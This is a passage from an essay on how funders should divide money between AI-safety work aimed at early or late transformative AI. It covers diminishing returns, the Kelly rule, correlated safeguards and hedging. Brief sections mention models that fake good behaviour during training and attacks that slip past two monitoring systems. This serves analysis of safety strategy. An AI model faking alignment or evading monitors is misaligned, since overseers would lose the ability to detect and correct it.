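In the running example, suppose the yields of 3 for early work and 1 for late work now apply to the next dollar after a line of work has received $50 million. If the funder splits $100 million evenly, the next dollar produces 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units of expected good in early work and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 in late work, so some money should move to early work. The amount to move depends on the curvature. At a curvature of 1, the funder should give $56.25 million to early work and $43.75 million to late work. Early work then has 1.125 times $50 million, so its next dollar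 produces 0.9/1.125 = 0.8 units. Late work has 0.875 times $50 million, so its next dollar also produces 0.7/0.875 = 0.8 units.

A funder with $1 billion would use the same percentages, provided both lines have the same constant curvature. The formula applies to all the money going to the two lines, so it gives one funder's split only if nobody else funds them.

### How much the curve matters

The table shows the best split at several curvatures. The last column repeats the calculation with equal leverage, meaning that a dollar of early work does as much good if AI comes early as a dollar of late work does if AI comes late.

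| Curvature | Effect of doubled spending on the value of the next dollar | Early share if early work has 3 times the leverage | Early share if leverage is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 0% |
| 0.375 | falls by 23% | 66% | 9% |
| 0.5 | falls by 29% | 62% | 16% |
| 1 | falls by 50% | 56% | 30% |
| 2 | falls by 75% | 53% | 40% |

If returns diminish slowly, most of the money goes to the timeline with even a small advantage in probability or leverage. The faster they diminish, the closer the split gets to half and half, whatever the funder believes about AI.

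Disagreements about dates therefore matter less when returns fall quickly. If leverage stays threefold and the probability of early arrival rises from 20% to 63%, the range between Ord's and Kokotajlo's earlier figures, the early share of the budget rises from 0% to 100% with linear returns. It rises from 32% to 99% at a curvature of 0.375, from 43% to 84% at 1, and from 46% to 69% at 2.

Mistakes about leverage work the same way. The two right-hand columns differ by a factor of three in the leverage of early work, and a funder could easily be wrong by that much. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that when Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, which assesses global health programmes and recommends the most cost-effective, both estimated the value of a sample of Coefficient Giving's grants, their figures differed by a factor of about three.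 In the running example, an error of that size moves the early share by 57 percentage points at a curvature of 0.375 but by only 14 at a curvature of 2.

An error in the curvature itself matters less. Suppose the true curvature is 0.375, so that the best early share is 66%. A funder who assumes a curvature of 1 and chooses 56% achieves only about 0.5% less expected good than the best split would. An even split achieves 1.3% less, and putting everything into early work achieves 14% less. Near the best split, the last dollars spent on early and later work do almost equal good, so moving some of them has little effect. A funder who is fairly sure about probability and leverage can therefore choose a sensible split without knowing the curvature precisely. With equal leverage, the choice of split matters more, and an even split achieves 11% less than the best one.

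At a curvature of 0.375, the 25% split that removes all variance does about 8% less good than the best split. As early work gains leverage, the zero-variance split gives it a smaller share, but the equal-value rule gives it a larger share at any curvature above zero.

The 56% at a curvature of 1 differs from the 30% chosen earlier by a funder who valued its own results on a logarithmic scale because leverage enters the two calculations differently. On the earlier funder's scale, the threefold leverage only adds a constant, ln 3, which doesn't affect the choice. Here the results themselves grow with the logarithm of spending, and the funder maximises their expected amount, 0.3 × 3 × ln *w* + 0.7 × ln(1 − *w*), leaving out constants. Leverage multiplies the logarithm in this formula, so it affects the split.

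### The Kelly rule

If returns are logarithmic and leverage is equal, the funder divides its money in proportion to the probabilities, with 30% for early work and 70% for late work. This is a case of the Kelly rule from gambling, which John Kelly published in 1956.

Imagine a gambler who bets a whole fortune in every round on two possible outcomes, which have probabilities of 30% and 70%. Money on the winning outcome doubles and the rest is lost. If the gambler puts a share *w* on the less likely outcome, the average growth of the fortune per round, on a logarithmic scale, is

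0.3 × ln(2*w*) + 0.7 × ln(2(1 − *w*))

This is highest when *w* is 30%. The funder's problem has the same form, so it has the same answer when leverage is equal, but the answers differ when it is unequal. A gambler who won three times as much on the less likely outcome would still bet 30% on it, just as the funder who took the logarithm of its results would still spend 30% on early work. A funder facing logarithmic returns would instead spend 56% on early work.

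Over enough rounds, a gambler who follows the Kelly rule almost certainly ends up richer than anyone using a different fixed split. After 20 rounds, the Kelly gambler, who bets 30–70, typically has about five times the original stake, while someone who bets everything on the likelier outcome each time has less than one chance in a thousand of having any money left. Some writers on philanthropy have concluded that funders should act as if value were logarithmic, whatever they really think an extra dollar is worth.

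The economist Paul Samuelson repeatedly objected, including in a 1979 paper, that someone who almost always ends up richer may still have a lower expected utility. In the 20-round game, betting everything on the likelier outcome leaves an average of about 837 times the stake, because there is a tiny chance of multiplying the stake a million times. The Kelly gambler's average is about 19 times the stake. A person who values every dollar equally should therefore prefer to bet everything, while a person with a curvature of 2 should be more cautious than Kelly and bet about 40–60.

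The Kelly rule gives a funder no independent reason to assume logarithmic returns. If returns happen to be logarithmic and leverage is equal, the funder should divide its money as Kelly's gambler would; otherwise, copying the gambler reduces the expected good. The long-run argument also fits AI timelines poorly, because transformative AI arrives only once and a funder can't reinvest its winnings in the next round.

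### Do research fields have logarithmic returns?

Other arguments for logarithmic returns come from the study of research. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas that contain many different problems, such as a scientific field or a set of policy campaigns. As a first approximation, over a reasonable range of spending, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of progress.

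Some evidence for logarithmic returns comes from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who in 1978 counted first-rate discoveries in science. They accumulated at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially, as they would under logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt finds the same pattern in American drug approvals, though he accepts that new drugs may have become more expensive to find for other reasons. The costs of many manufactured goods also fall by a roughly constant percentage each time production doubles. This fits logarithmic returns if firms learn in proportion to what they produce and each discovery cuts costs by a similar percentage.

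The theoretical argument starts from ignorance about how hard a problem is. If a solution is as likely to cost between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million, then spending $10 million gives a 50% chance of success, and another $10 million raises it to only 65%. Returns are logarithmic here only because the possible costs are assumed to be spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, so most of the conclusion is built into the assumption. If the costs were spread evenly over an ordinary scale from $1 million to $100 million, each extra $10 million would add about ten percentage points throughout.

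The value of research also may not be proportional to the number of results. Ten safety results may be worth more than ten times as much as one if a safe system needs all of them, or barely more than one if they all solve the same problem. Logarithmic growth in discoveries implies logarithmic growth in value only if every discovery is worth the same.

Returns may diminish more slowly in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that in mature fields the number of first-rate contributors rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors, while in new fields it rose with the square root. If value rises with the square root of spending, the curvature is 0.5, and the early share in the running example is 62%. AI safety is young enough for this to be relevant, although Cotton-Barratt notes that a count of good researchers may be a poor measure of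 progress.

Data on individual scientists suggest a figure between the two. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* looked at highly successful researchers at one leading American institution and found that a 1% rise in funding was associated with about 0.33% more publications and about 0.11% lower average quality. The number of publications alone implies a curvature of 0.67, and multiplying it by average quality raises the curvature to 0.78. Either value would put the early share at 58–59%. But returns may fall faster for one scientist than for a whole field, because a scientist has limited hours while a field can bring in new people.

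### The figure for global health

The best-known estimate for a philanthropic cause is lower than all of these. In 2021, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) estimated the curvature of the opportunities GiveWell recommends at 0.375. It did so by fitting a curve to GiveWell's projections, which the staff involved considered quite uncertain.

GiveWell's more recent grantmaking allows a rough check. Earlier in 2026, GiveWell lowered its minimum standard for a grant from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, as its grants were rising from $418 million in 2025 towards $1 billion. If the new standard is low enough for GiveWell to grant the full $1 billion, the implied curvature is about 0.33. But GiveWell estimated that the lower standard might add only about $90 million of grants this year, which implies a curvature of about 1.5. Both calculations are crude, but the gap between them is plausible.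 Charities need time to hire staff and expand into new regions, so returns to extra money can fall steeply within a year but much more gently over several.

There are also good reasons not to apply 0.375 to catastrophic risk. Many of GiveWell's programmes deliver bed nets, vitamins or vaccines, and when one district has enough, another usually needs them almost as much. Research and advocacy depend more on finding particular people, so Open Philanthropy expected their returns to be closer to logarithmic.

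A broad category such as "early work" should have a lower curvature than any one research agenda within it, as long as it contains many different projects. Suppose a funder can choose among many equally valuable projects, each with a curvature of η, whose existing funding is spread evenly from zero to a large sum. The funder gives to the least-funded projects first and brings them all up to the same level. As that level rises, more projects fall below it, so reaching a level *x* costs an amount proportional to *x*². The level therefore grows only with the square root of the budget, and the curvature for the funder as a whole is η/2.

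In 2020, Michael Dickens roughly estimated the curvature for global health at 1 or more, and perhaps above 3. His estimate measures how much less a dollar is worth when the whole economy is richer and poor people have more to spend on themselves, which matters for how a funder invests its endowment. Dividing a fixed grant budget requires a different curvature, one that holds everything except spending constant.

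### When each safeguard cuts the same share of the risk

Catastrophic risk may not have a constant curvature at all. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if every safeguard fails, the safeguards fail independently, and each has the same chance of failing and the same cost. Every unit of spending then multiplies the remaining risk by the same fraction, *q*. If the risk without any spending is *b*, the chance of survival after spending *x* is

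1 − *b* × *q*^*x*

and the curvature is *x* × ln(1/*q*). It starts at zero and rises in proportion to spending, and the initial risk *b* makes no difference to it.

If each $50 million halves the remaining risk, the curvature is 0.35 when spending is $25 million, 0.69 at $50 million and 1.39 at $100 million. So even if everyone accepted this model, no single curvature would describe a cause. A poorly funded field would have nearly linear returns, and a well-funded one would have returns that fell faster than a logarithm's. Curvature also depends on how much safety each dollar buys, because a field where money is more effective uses up its best opportunities sooner.

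A version of the running example shows how this affects the split. Suppose that, without any spending, the chance of catastrophe is 60% if AI arrives early and 20% if it arrives late. Early arrival has a probability of 30% and late arrival 70%, so the two cases contribute 18 and 14 percentage points to the overall risk of 32%. Suppose also that every $50 million of early work halves the risk if AI is early, and every $50 million of late work halves it if AI is late, though this is far too generous.

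A funder should put its first $18 million entirely into early work, which reduces the early contribution to overall risk from 18 percentage points to 14. After that, the next dollar does equal good in both lines, and the funder should divide the rest evenly. With $100 million, early work gets 59% and overall risk falls to 15.9%, compared with 18.5% if all the money went to early work. With $1 billion, the early share is 51%. The gap between the two lines stays at $18 million however large the budget, so in this model a funder with a small budget should specialise and one with a large budget should split it almost evenly.

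Real safeguards rarely fail independently. Two monitoring systems built on the same AI model may miss the same attack. The second then adds less protection than an independent one would, and returns fall even faster.

### How a large funder applies the rule

Coefficient Giving has used diminishing returns to justify dividing its budget since 2016, when it set out its policy of worldview diversification. It judged that causes such as farm animal welfare and risks from advanced AI could each absorb tens of millions of dollars a year before returns fell sharply. Beyond that, it thought giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much, though it described this as an intuition.

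In its example, a funder chooses among ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget achieves 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in any other, and ten times as much money only doubles the result, then spending the whole budget on the best worldview achieves 10 units. Dividing the budget evenly among all ten achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units.

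Diminishing returns justify funding all ten worldviews, but an uneven split does better than an even one. If ten times the money always does twice the good, the curvature is about 0.7, and the equal-value rule gives 53% of the budget to the best worldview and about 5% to each of the other nine. This raises the total to 15.7.

The argument weakens as the differences between causes grow. If one cause were a thousand times as good as the rest, the same curvature would leave almost nothing for the others. Coefficient Giving accepted this, and also advised against worldview diversification for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, because such a donor doesn't spend enough to exhaust the best opportunities.

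Coefficient Giving now applies the equal-value rule explicitly in global health. It sets a bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will make a grant, and compares it with GiveWell's. If the two differ, moving money to the side with the higher bar does more good at no extra cost. In July 2026, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving was halving its bar. A dollar now has to do as much good as giving about $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, down from about $2,000. To bring the two bars closer together, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion.

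Coefficient Giving considers GiveWell's curve flatter than its own, so a change in the bar should affect its spending on GiveWell's programmes more than its other spending. Under the formula, halving the bar should double spending in an area with a curvature of 1 and multiply it by 6.3 in an area with a curvature of 0.375. The commitment to GiveWell rose by a factor of 5.7. The close match to 6.3 is partly luck, because GiveWell has other donors and Coefficient Giving also wanted a partner that could spend a lot of money quickly.

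### AI safety and biosecurity

We know of no public estimate from 2025 or 2026 of how quickly returns diminish in AI safety, biosecurity or nuclear risk. Some years ago, Open Philanthropy staff were working on estimates for causes outside global health, but they didn't want to publish preliminary conclusions. A funder dividing money between early and late work therefore has to rely on comparisons with other fields and on what grantmakers report.

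Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million, and had passed $150 million before the end of 2026. If nothing else changed, sixfold growth in AI safety spending would cut the value of the next dollar by about half at a curvature of 0.375 and by 83% at a curvature of 1.

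Much else changed as spending grew. Grantmakers came to expect transformative AI sooner, which raises the expected value of early work at any level of spending. New organisations appeared, and experienced people left AI companies to start projects. Coefficient Giving still finds more good proposals than it is willing to fund. That could be because returns fall slowly or because the supply of projects has grown along with the money, and the spending figures alone can't show which.

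In the same announcement, Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its impact and points out that organisations need time to hire and make plans. Early work mostly has to use people who are already qualified, while late work can also use researchers who are still to be trained. Once the qualified people are all busy, extra money for early work goes into higher salaries or less suitable staff. Some early work can avoid this by buying computing power instead, but on the whole early work probably has the higher curvature, much as GiveWell's opportunities seem steeper over one year than over several.

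When two lines have different curvatures, the best percentages depend on the size of the budget. Suppose early work has a curvature of 1 and late work 0.375, with leverage still 3 and 1 when each line receives $50 million. A funder with $100 million should spend about 59% on early work, close to the answers above, while a funder with $1 billion should spend only about 18%. About $124 million of the extra $900 million goes to early work and the rest to late work, even though early work was the better use of the first dollar.

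## What correlation between lines of work does to expected results

The calculations so far add together the results of each line of work. An investor's returns also add together, so correlation between assets changes a portfolio's variance but not its expected return. The results of work against catastrophe often can't simply be added. Two projects may guard against the same danger, so that the second success contributes nothing, or each may be useless without the other. Correlation between their successes then changes the expected result, so even a risk-neutral funder has a reason to care about it.

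### Two safeguards

Suppose a funder pays for two safeguards against a catastrophe, and each has a 60% chance of working. Either one may be enough, as when two monitoring systems watch for the same attack, or survival may require both, as when a safety technique protects nobody until a law makes companies use it.

| Correlation | Chance that both work | Survival if either suffices | Survival if both are necessary |
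|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect positive | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| None (independent) | 36% | 84% | 36% |
| Strongest negative | 20% | 100% | 20% |

The chance that at least one safeguard works is 60% + 60% minus the chance that both do, so a change in correlation that raises one of the last two columns lowers the other by the same amount. The lowest possible correlation here is about −0.67 rather than −1, because each safeguard fails only 40% of the time. Even if the failures never coincide, both safeguards work in the remaining 20% of cases.

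The expected number of working safeguards is 1.2 in every row. This is the quantity that behaves like an investor's return, but survival isn't proportional to it. Let *v* be the protection from one working safeguard as a fraction of the protection from two, and let *m* be the chance that both work. The expected protection is then

1.2*v* + (1 − 2*v*)*m*

If *v* is one half, *m* drops out and correlation does not affect the mean, as in finance. If one safeguard gives more than half the protection of two, the safeguards are substitutes and the funder should want low correlation. If it gives less than half, they are complements and the funder should want high correlation.

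Correlation can matter more than reliability. If a funder already has a safeguard that works 60% of the time and either safeguard is enough for survival (substitutes), adding an equally reliable one that fails whenever the first does gains nothing. Adding an independent one that works only 30% of the time raises survival to 72%. If both safeguards must work (complements), a second 60% safeguard that always succeeds when the first does gives 60% survival, while an independent one that works 90% of the time gives only 54%.

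### Safeguards that fail for the same reason

AI companies increasingly combine several imperfect safety techniques, in the hope that one will hold if another fails. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this works only if the techniques fail under different conditions. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

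Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. The cheapest techniques had the most such conditions in common. One of these techniques rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, another has an AI do the rating, and a third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three might fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer were not much easier than producing one.

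Two other techniques overlapped much less. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and alter the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. The only condition that clearly threatened both was a model that generalised dangerously from its safety training. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them, and say that funders should often prefer a less correlated technique to a more reliable one. It's still unknown whether debate works in practice or fits how companies train their models.

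These judgements come from theory, not measurement, and techniques that share a weakness don't always fail together. If two techniques each miss 20% of deceptive models and their failures are independent, only 4% of those models get past both. The comparison shows a funder where to look for correlation but not how strong it is.

### The arrival date as a common factor

The date of transformative AI can make projects fail together even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose ten research projects each need twenty years, each has a 50% chance of success if it gets that time, and one success would be enough. As in the running example, AI has a 30% chance of arriving early, before any of the projects can finish.

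Each project then has a 35% chance of success overall. If the ten were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 98.7%. Because they share a deadline, it is 69.9%, and adding more slow projects cannot raise it above 70%. The correlation between any two is only about 0.23, so a funder who compared them in pairs could easily miss the problem.

An eleventh slow project would add about 0.03 percentage points. A project with a 50% chance of success if AI arrives early, and none otherwise, would add 15 points.

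A shared deadline helps when projects are complements. If a plan needs all three of these slow projects to succeed, its chance of success is 8.8%, compared with 4.3% if the projects had the same individual odds but were independent. Funders should therefore match the parts of a plan by date. If a safety technique is useless without a treaty, having the technique ready in two years helps little when the treaty will take fifteen.

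Early and late work should not get a bonus for their perfect negative correlation, even though negative correlation raised survival from 84% to 100% in the case of the two safeguards. Low correlation helps substitutes by preventing duplication, and at best their separate contributions add up in full. The running example already adds the contributions of early and late work in full, because the two never help in the same state, so a bonus would count the same benefit twice.

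The early project above, for example, adds 15 points whether the funder has ten slow projects or none. The funder should choose it over an eleventh slow project because slow projects have diminishing returns, not because early and late work are negatively correlated.

In the running example, a share *w* of early work has an expected yield of 0.3 × 3*w* + 0.7 × (1 − *w*), or 0.7 + 0.2*w*. Suppose instead that early and late work paid off independently, with the same chances of 30% and 70%. Each split's expected yield would not change, but the yield of the 25% split would no longer be certain.

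### Surviving every catastrophe

The reasoning changes for different catastrophes, because humanity has to survive all of them. If the dangers are independent, the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each one. Reducing one risk therefore makes reducing another more valuable. For example, preventing a pandemic achieves little if nuclear war is about to end the world.

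Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) work out in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* how to divide a budget among risks when each dollar spent on a risk adds a fixed amount to the chance of surviving it. For each risk, the funder divides the chance of survival by the amount a dollar adds to it, then funds the risk with the lowest ratio first. Spending raises that ratio, and once it equals the next lowest, the funder splits the money between those two risks so that their ratios rise together.

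The rule can favour what looks like the smaller improvement. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% lifts overall survival from 1.6% to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% lifts it only to 3.2%.

The need to survive more than one danger can justify dividing a budget even when returns to each kind of work are linear. If humanity has a 50% chance of surviving each of two dangers and a budget can add 20 percentage points in total to those chances, an even split gives 60% × 60% = 36%, while spending everything on reducing one danger gives 70% × 50% = 35%. The advantage almost vanishes when the risks are small. With a 95% chance of surviving each danger and 4 points to add, an even split gives 94.09% and spending everything on one gives 94.05%.

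This argument does not apply to early and late AI. AI will arrive either early or late, so humanity has to survive only one of the two. The funder therefore averages the two cases instead of multiplying them, and with linear returns, putting everything into one is still best.

People seem to divide such budgets too evenly. Elga and colleagues asked 783 Americans to split an imaginary $100 million among three risks. On average, they spread the money more evenly than the rule recommends and gave too little to the dangers humanity was least likely to survive. The pattern persisted when the problem was presented in other ways. However, many of the imaginary risks were far larger than most estimates of real ones, and the baseline chance of survival matters much less when risks are small.

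For a funder who expects AI to be very dangerous, the interaction is big enough to matter. Under the earlier assumption, the chance of an AI catastrophe without further spending is 60% if AI arrives early and 20% if it arrives late. A project that cuts an independent pandemic risk by one percentage point in both cases adds 0.4 points to overall survival in the early case and 0.8 in the late case, or 0.68 on average. If AI safety work halves both AI risks, the same project adds 0.84 points on average, nearly a quarter more.

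Pessimistic forecasts can therefore weaken the case for some safety work. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that under a range of models, pessimism about existential risk tends to make reducing it less valuable. This is compatible with Elga and colleagues' advice to favour the danger that humanity is least likely to survive, because a high risk is a reason to spend more on reducing that risk but lowers the value of work on every other one.

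### Projects too large to judge one at a time

Catastrophes that leave people alive but poorer can interact in the opposite way. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) models disasters that each destroy a fraction of society's consumption. In its simplest example, two disasters will each halve consumption at a future date unless they are prevented. With a curvature of 2, society would give up 40% of its consumption, now and at that date, to prevent either one, but only 60% to prevent both.

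If preventing each of two disasters costs 35% of consumption, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But society does best by preventing only one, because once it has done so, preventing the other is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption, less than the 35% it costs.

Martin and Pindyck sum up their general result as "benefits add, costs multiply". They convert the benefit and cost of preventing each disaster into changes in well-being, *B* and *K*. For curvatures above 1, the best set of disasters to prevent is the one with the highest value of

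(1 + *B*₁ + *B*₂ + …) / [(1 + *K*₁)(1 + *K*₂)…]

where both the sum and the product cover only the disasters in the set. Suppose the first disaster has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and two others each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. Preventing only the first scores 1.33, which beats preventing only one of the others. Preventing all three scores 1.37. But the best choice is to prevent the second and third and accept the first, which scores 1.41. A government that started with the best single project and then looked for the next best would never find this answer.

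At these curvatures, preventing one disaster makes preventing the next less worthwhile. Society can expect to be richer later, so a further loss would hurt it less, and it has already given up some consumption to pay for the first project. At a curvature of 1, this interaction disappears and society can judge each project separately. But extinction leaves nobody to suffer a second loss, so preventing one extinction makes preventing another more valuable. A funder who works on both extinction and recoverable disasters can't assume the interaction always runs in the same direction.

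Martin and Pindyck's result matters more to governments than to foundations. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works for a few projects that are small compared with the economy, such as one foundation's grants, but it can fail for many small projects together. If preventing each of a large number of small disasters is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should prevent only about 17 of them at a curvature of 2, and about 6 at a curvature of 4. But with extinction risks, the value of even a small grant is proportional to the chance of surviving everything else.

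### How AI's date changes other risks

The arrival date of superintelligent AI also determines how long the world is exposed to other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates state risks from step risks. State risks, such as nuclear war and asteroid strikes, build up for as long as the world remains vulnerable. Step risks come with a particular transition, such as the arrival of the first superintelligent AI or the spread of technology for engineering pandemics. A safe superintelligent AI could remove most of the other dangers, so a late arrival would leave more time for one of them to cause a catastrophe first.

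The paper's rough guess is that each year of delay would cut the risk from AI by about one percentage point, because researchers would have another year to make AI safe. State risks would add only about 0.003 points a year. Other step risks are more serious. The paper uses Ord's 2020 estimates to put them at about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI.

Spread evenly over the century, that 8% is about 0.08 percentage points a year. If AI arrives in forty years, earlier catastrophes would therefore remove roughly 3% of the value of late AI safety work. This makes late AI safety work and work on other catastrophes complements, but only weak ones on these figures. AI's arrival date matters much more to the value of work on other catastrophes. If AI arrives in three years and either destroys civilisation or makes it secure, a biosecurity programme that needs twenty years achieves nothing.

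These figures are weak evidence about whether delay is good overall. The one-point guess assumes that AI risk would start at 50% in 2022 and fall steadily to almost nothing over fifty years. If safety research reduced the risk only a tenth as fast, a year's delay would lower AI risk by about as much as it added in other step risks.

### Forecasting errors that funders share

Funders' mistakes can be correlated too. If they read the same forecasts and consult the same advisers, they may all move money towards early work or away from it together. This can lower the expected result even for a risk-neutral community, because each extra dollar spent on the same kind of work achieves less than the one before.

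Suppose ten funders have $10 million each and the true probability that AI arrives early is 30%. Returns grow with the square root of spending, as they might in a young field, and the best share of the money to spend on early work is 62%. Each funder is equally likely to believe that the probability is 10% or 50%, and divides its money in the proportions that would be right for the whole $100 million if its belief were true. A funder that believes the probability is 10% puts 10% of its money into early work, and one that believes it is 50% puts in 90%.

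If all ten funders rely on the same adviser, the community's early share is either 10% or 90%, and it achieves on average 11% less than it would with the best split. If their errors are independent, the extremes partly cancel out and the average loss falls to 1.6%, even though no funder has become better at forecasting or more averse to risk. With linear returns, independence would not change the expected good, because a misplaced dollar would do the same harm whatever the other funders did.

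Independent forecasts can give better results than a shared one even if they are somewhat less accurate. If the shared adviser's errors were half as large, so that the adviser said either 20% or 40%, the average loss would be 2.7%. That is still more than the average loss with ten independent funders whose errors were twice as large as the adviser's. But a good enough shared forecast would lead to a smaller loss than the independent ones, so funders shouldn't ignore the best evidence just to be different.

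Independent forecasts are also more useful when funders pool them. If ten forecasts each typically miss by ten years and their errors are independent, their average typically misses by about three. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average typically misses by more than seven, and adding a thousand more such forecasts would barely reduce that. Funders would do better to write down their own probabilities before hearing anyone else's, and to record which forecasts they relied on.

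No published study seems to measure how closely funders' timelines agree or how much their errors overlap, so the evidence is indirect. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* notes that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. That shows how far one adviser's view can shift, but not whether other funders followed her.

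The evidence that forecasters share errors is stronger. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and company leaders erred as groups in opposite directions. A funder who already listens to several superforecasters would probably learn more from an outsider than from another superforecaster. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also shortened their timelines together, days after METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. They may have been right, but anyone who relied on that estimate shares any errors in it.

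### Covariances without a price history

An investor can use years of prices to estimate how two shares move together. Grants have no market price, and many produce a single result that takes years to appear. A funder with 50 grants has 1,225 pairs and usually no repeated observations of any pair. Transformative AI will also arrive only once, so the funder can't observe how the same grants perform across many arrival dates.

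The lack of data is worst for the largest risks. Martin and Pindyck had a relatively large amount of data on floods, storms and earthquakes, but for nuclear terrorism they had to use several authors' subjective estimates of how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. Estimating how two grants against such disasters might fail together is harder still.

A funder who doesn't know the covariance between two projects can only put bounds on their combined chance of success. If either project alone would be enough for survival and each works 60% of the time, the chance of survival could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. To narrow this range, the funder can ask what would make one project fail and whether the same event would make the other fail too. "AI arrives within three years" is one such event, and it's much easier to judge than a correlation coefficient.

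Developers can measure the correlation between some safeguards directly. Suppose they test two monitoring systems on the same 1,000 simulated attacks, and each misses 100. If the errors were independent, about 10 attacks would get past both systems. If 60 do, the correlation is about 0.56, and the two systems together let through 6% of attacks instead of 1%. This result holds only for attacks like those in the test, and a more capable AI may find others.

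## Whether work aimed at early or late AI is a hedge

Most of the grants that funders of catastrophic-risk work call hedges are bets that are good or bad in their own right. Funders often say, for example, that they pay for emergency planning to hedge against transformative AI arriving soon, or for pandemic preparedness to hedge against it arriving late. In finance, a hedger already holds something that could lose value and will usually give up some expected return to limit the loss. Most of these grants don't fit that description. The real disagreement about them is over leverage, the good a dollar does on a given timeline.

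### How a financial hedge works

The US futures regulator's glossary (CFTC, 2023) describes a hedger as someone who takes a position in a futures market opposite to the one they hold in the ordinary market, to minimise the risk of losing money when prices change. A futures contract fixes the price of a later sale. If the price of wheat falls before harvest, a farmer will earn less from the crop but make a profit on any wheat futures they have already sold.

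The farmer has to decide how many bushels of futures to sell for each bushel of wheat. This number is the hedge ratio, *h*. Write σ₁ for the standard deviation of changes in the wheat price, σ₂ for that of changes in the futures price, and ρ for the correlation between them. The variance that remains per bushel is

σ₁² − 2*h*ρσ₁σ₂ + *h*²σ₂²

The middle term is the risk that the futures offset, and the last term is the risk that they add. The total is lowest at the minimum-variance hedge ratio,

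*h* = ρσ₁/σ₂

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026), which proposes futures contracts for AI computing, gives a short proof and credits the framework to Johnson (1960) and Ederington (1979). Suppose the standard deviation is $1.00 a bushel for the wheat price and $1.25 for the futures price, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The farmer should sell futures for 0.72 bushels for each bushel of wheat. The share of the variance this removes is the square of the correlation, or 81%. If the correlation were only 0.5, the best hedge would remove 25%.

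Protection normally costs money on average. A homeowner might pay $1,000 a year to insure against a 1-in-500 chance of losing $400,000. The expected payout is $800, so the policy costs $200 a year on average, and a risk-neutral homeowner wouldn't buy it. Investors can protect themselves against a stock market crash by buying put options, which pay out if the market falls below a set level. *Tail Risk Hedging* (2021), from the investment firm AQR, reports that buying these options has historically lost money. Futures can be cheaper, since they cost nothing on average if their expected return is zero.

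In *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (2011), Cotter and Hanly use a formula that separates the wish to make money from the wish to reduce risk. For a company that buys petrol and wants protection against a price rise, the best hedge ratio is

(expected return on futures)/(2λσ₂²) + covariance/σ₂²

where λ measures risk aversion. The first term is speculation, and the second is the minimum-variance hedge. As risk aversion rises, the speculative term shrinks towards zero. As it falls, speculation dominates, so a buyer with almost no risk aversion would hold futures only for their expected return.

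This suggests testing a grant by asking whether a risk-neutral funder would also make it. If so, the grant's expected value is enough to justify it, and calling it a hedge gives no further reason to make it.

In the running example, the minimum-variance hedge for a funder who holds only late work is one dollar of early work for every three of late work, which is the 25% split. Moving to this split raises the expected yield from 0.70 to 0.75 per dollar, and a risk-neutral funder would move the rest of the budget into early work too. Only a funder who starts with all early work has to give up expected yield for certainty, losing 0.15 units per dollar to reach the same split.

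### Giving early arrival extra weight

Ord's Forethought essay recommends hedging against transformative AI coming soon, "while we are least prepared". He suggests focusing somewhat more on short timelines than their probability alone would justify, and strongly urges governments, academics and civil society to do so.

His reason is that if the world is unprepared, many cheap precautions are still available, and each may remove a lot of risk. For the same reason, a risk-neutral funder, who doesn't mind variance, would also give early arrival more weight than its probability. Suppose returns are logarithmic and the chance of early arrival is Ord's 1 in 5. If a dollar does as much good whether AI arrives early or late, early work should get 20% of the money. If it does twice as much good when AI arrives early, the share rises to 33%, and if it does three times as much, to 43%.

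Leverage depends on how much risk there is and on whether there is still time to reduce it, so being unprepared doesn't guarantee high leverage. If AI arrived next month, the danger might be at its greatest, but a new grant could do almost nothing about it.

When every dollar does as much good as the last, a small change in leverage can shift the whole budget between early and late work. The table uses the 30% chance of early arrival and holds the yield of late work at 1.

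| Leverage of early work | Expected good per dollar of early work | Expected good per dollar of late work | Risk-neutral funder's choice | Early share that removes all variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | All late | 50% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | All late | 33% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | All early | 25% |

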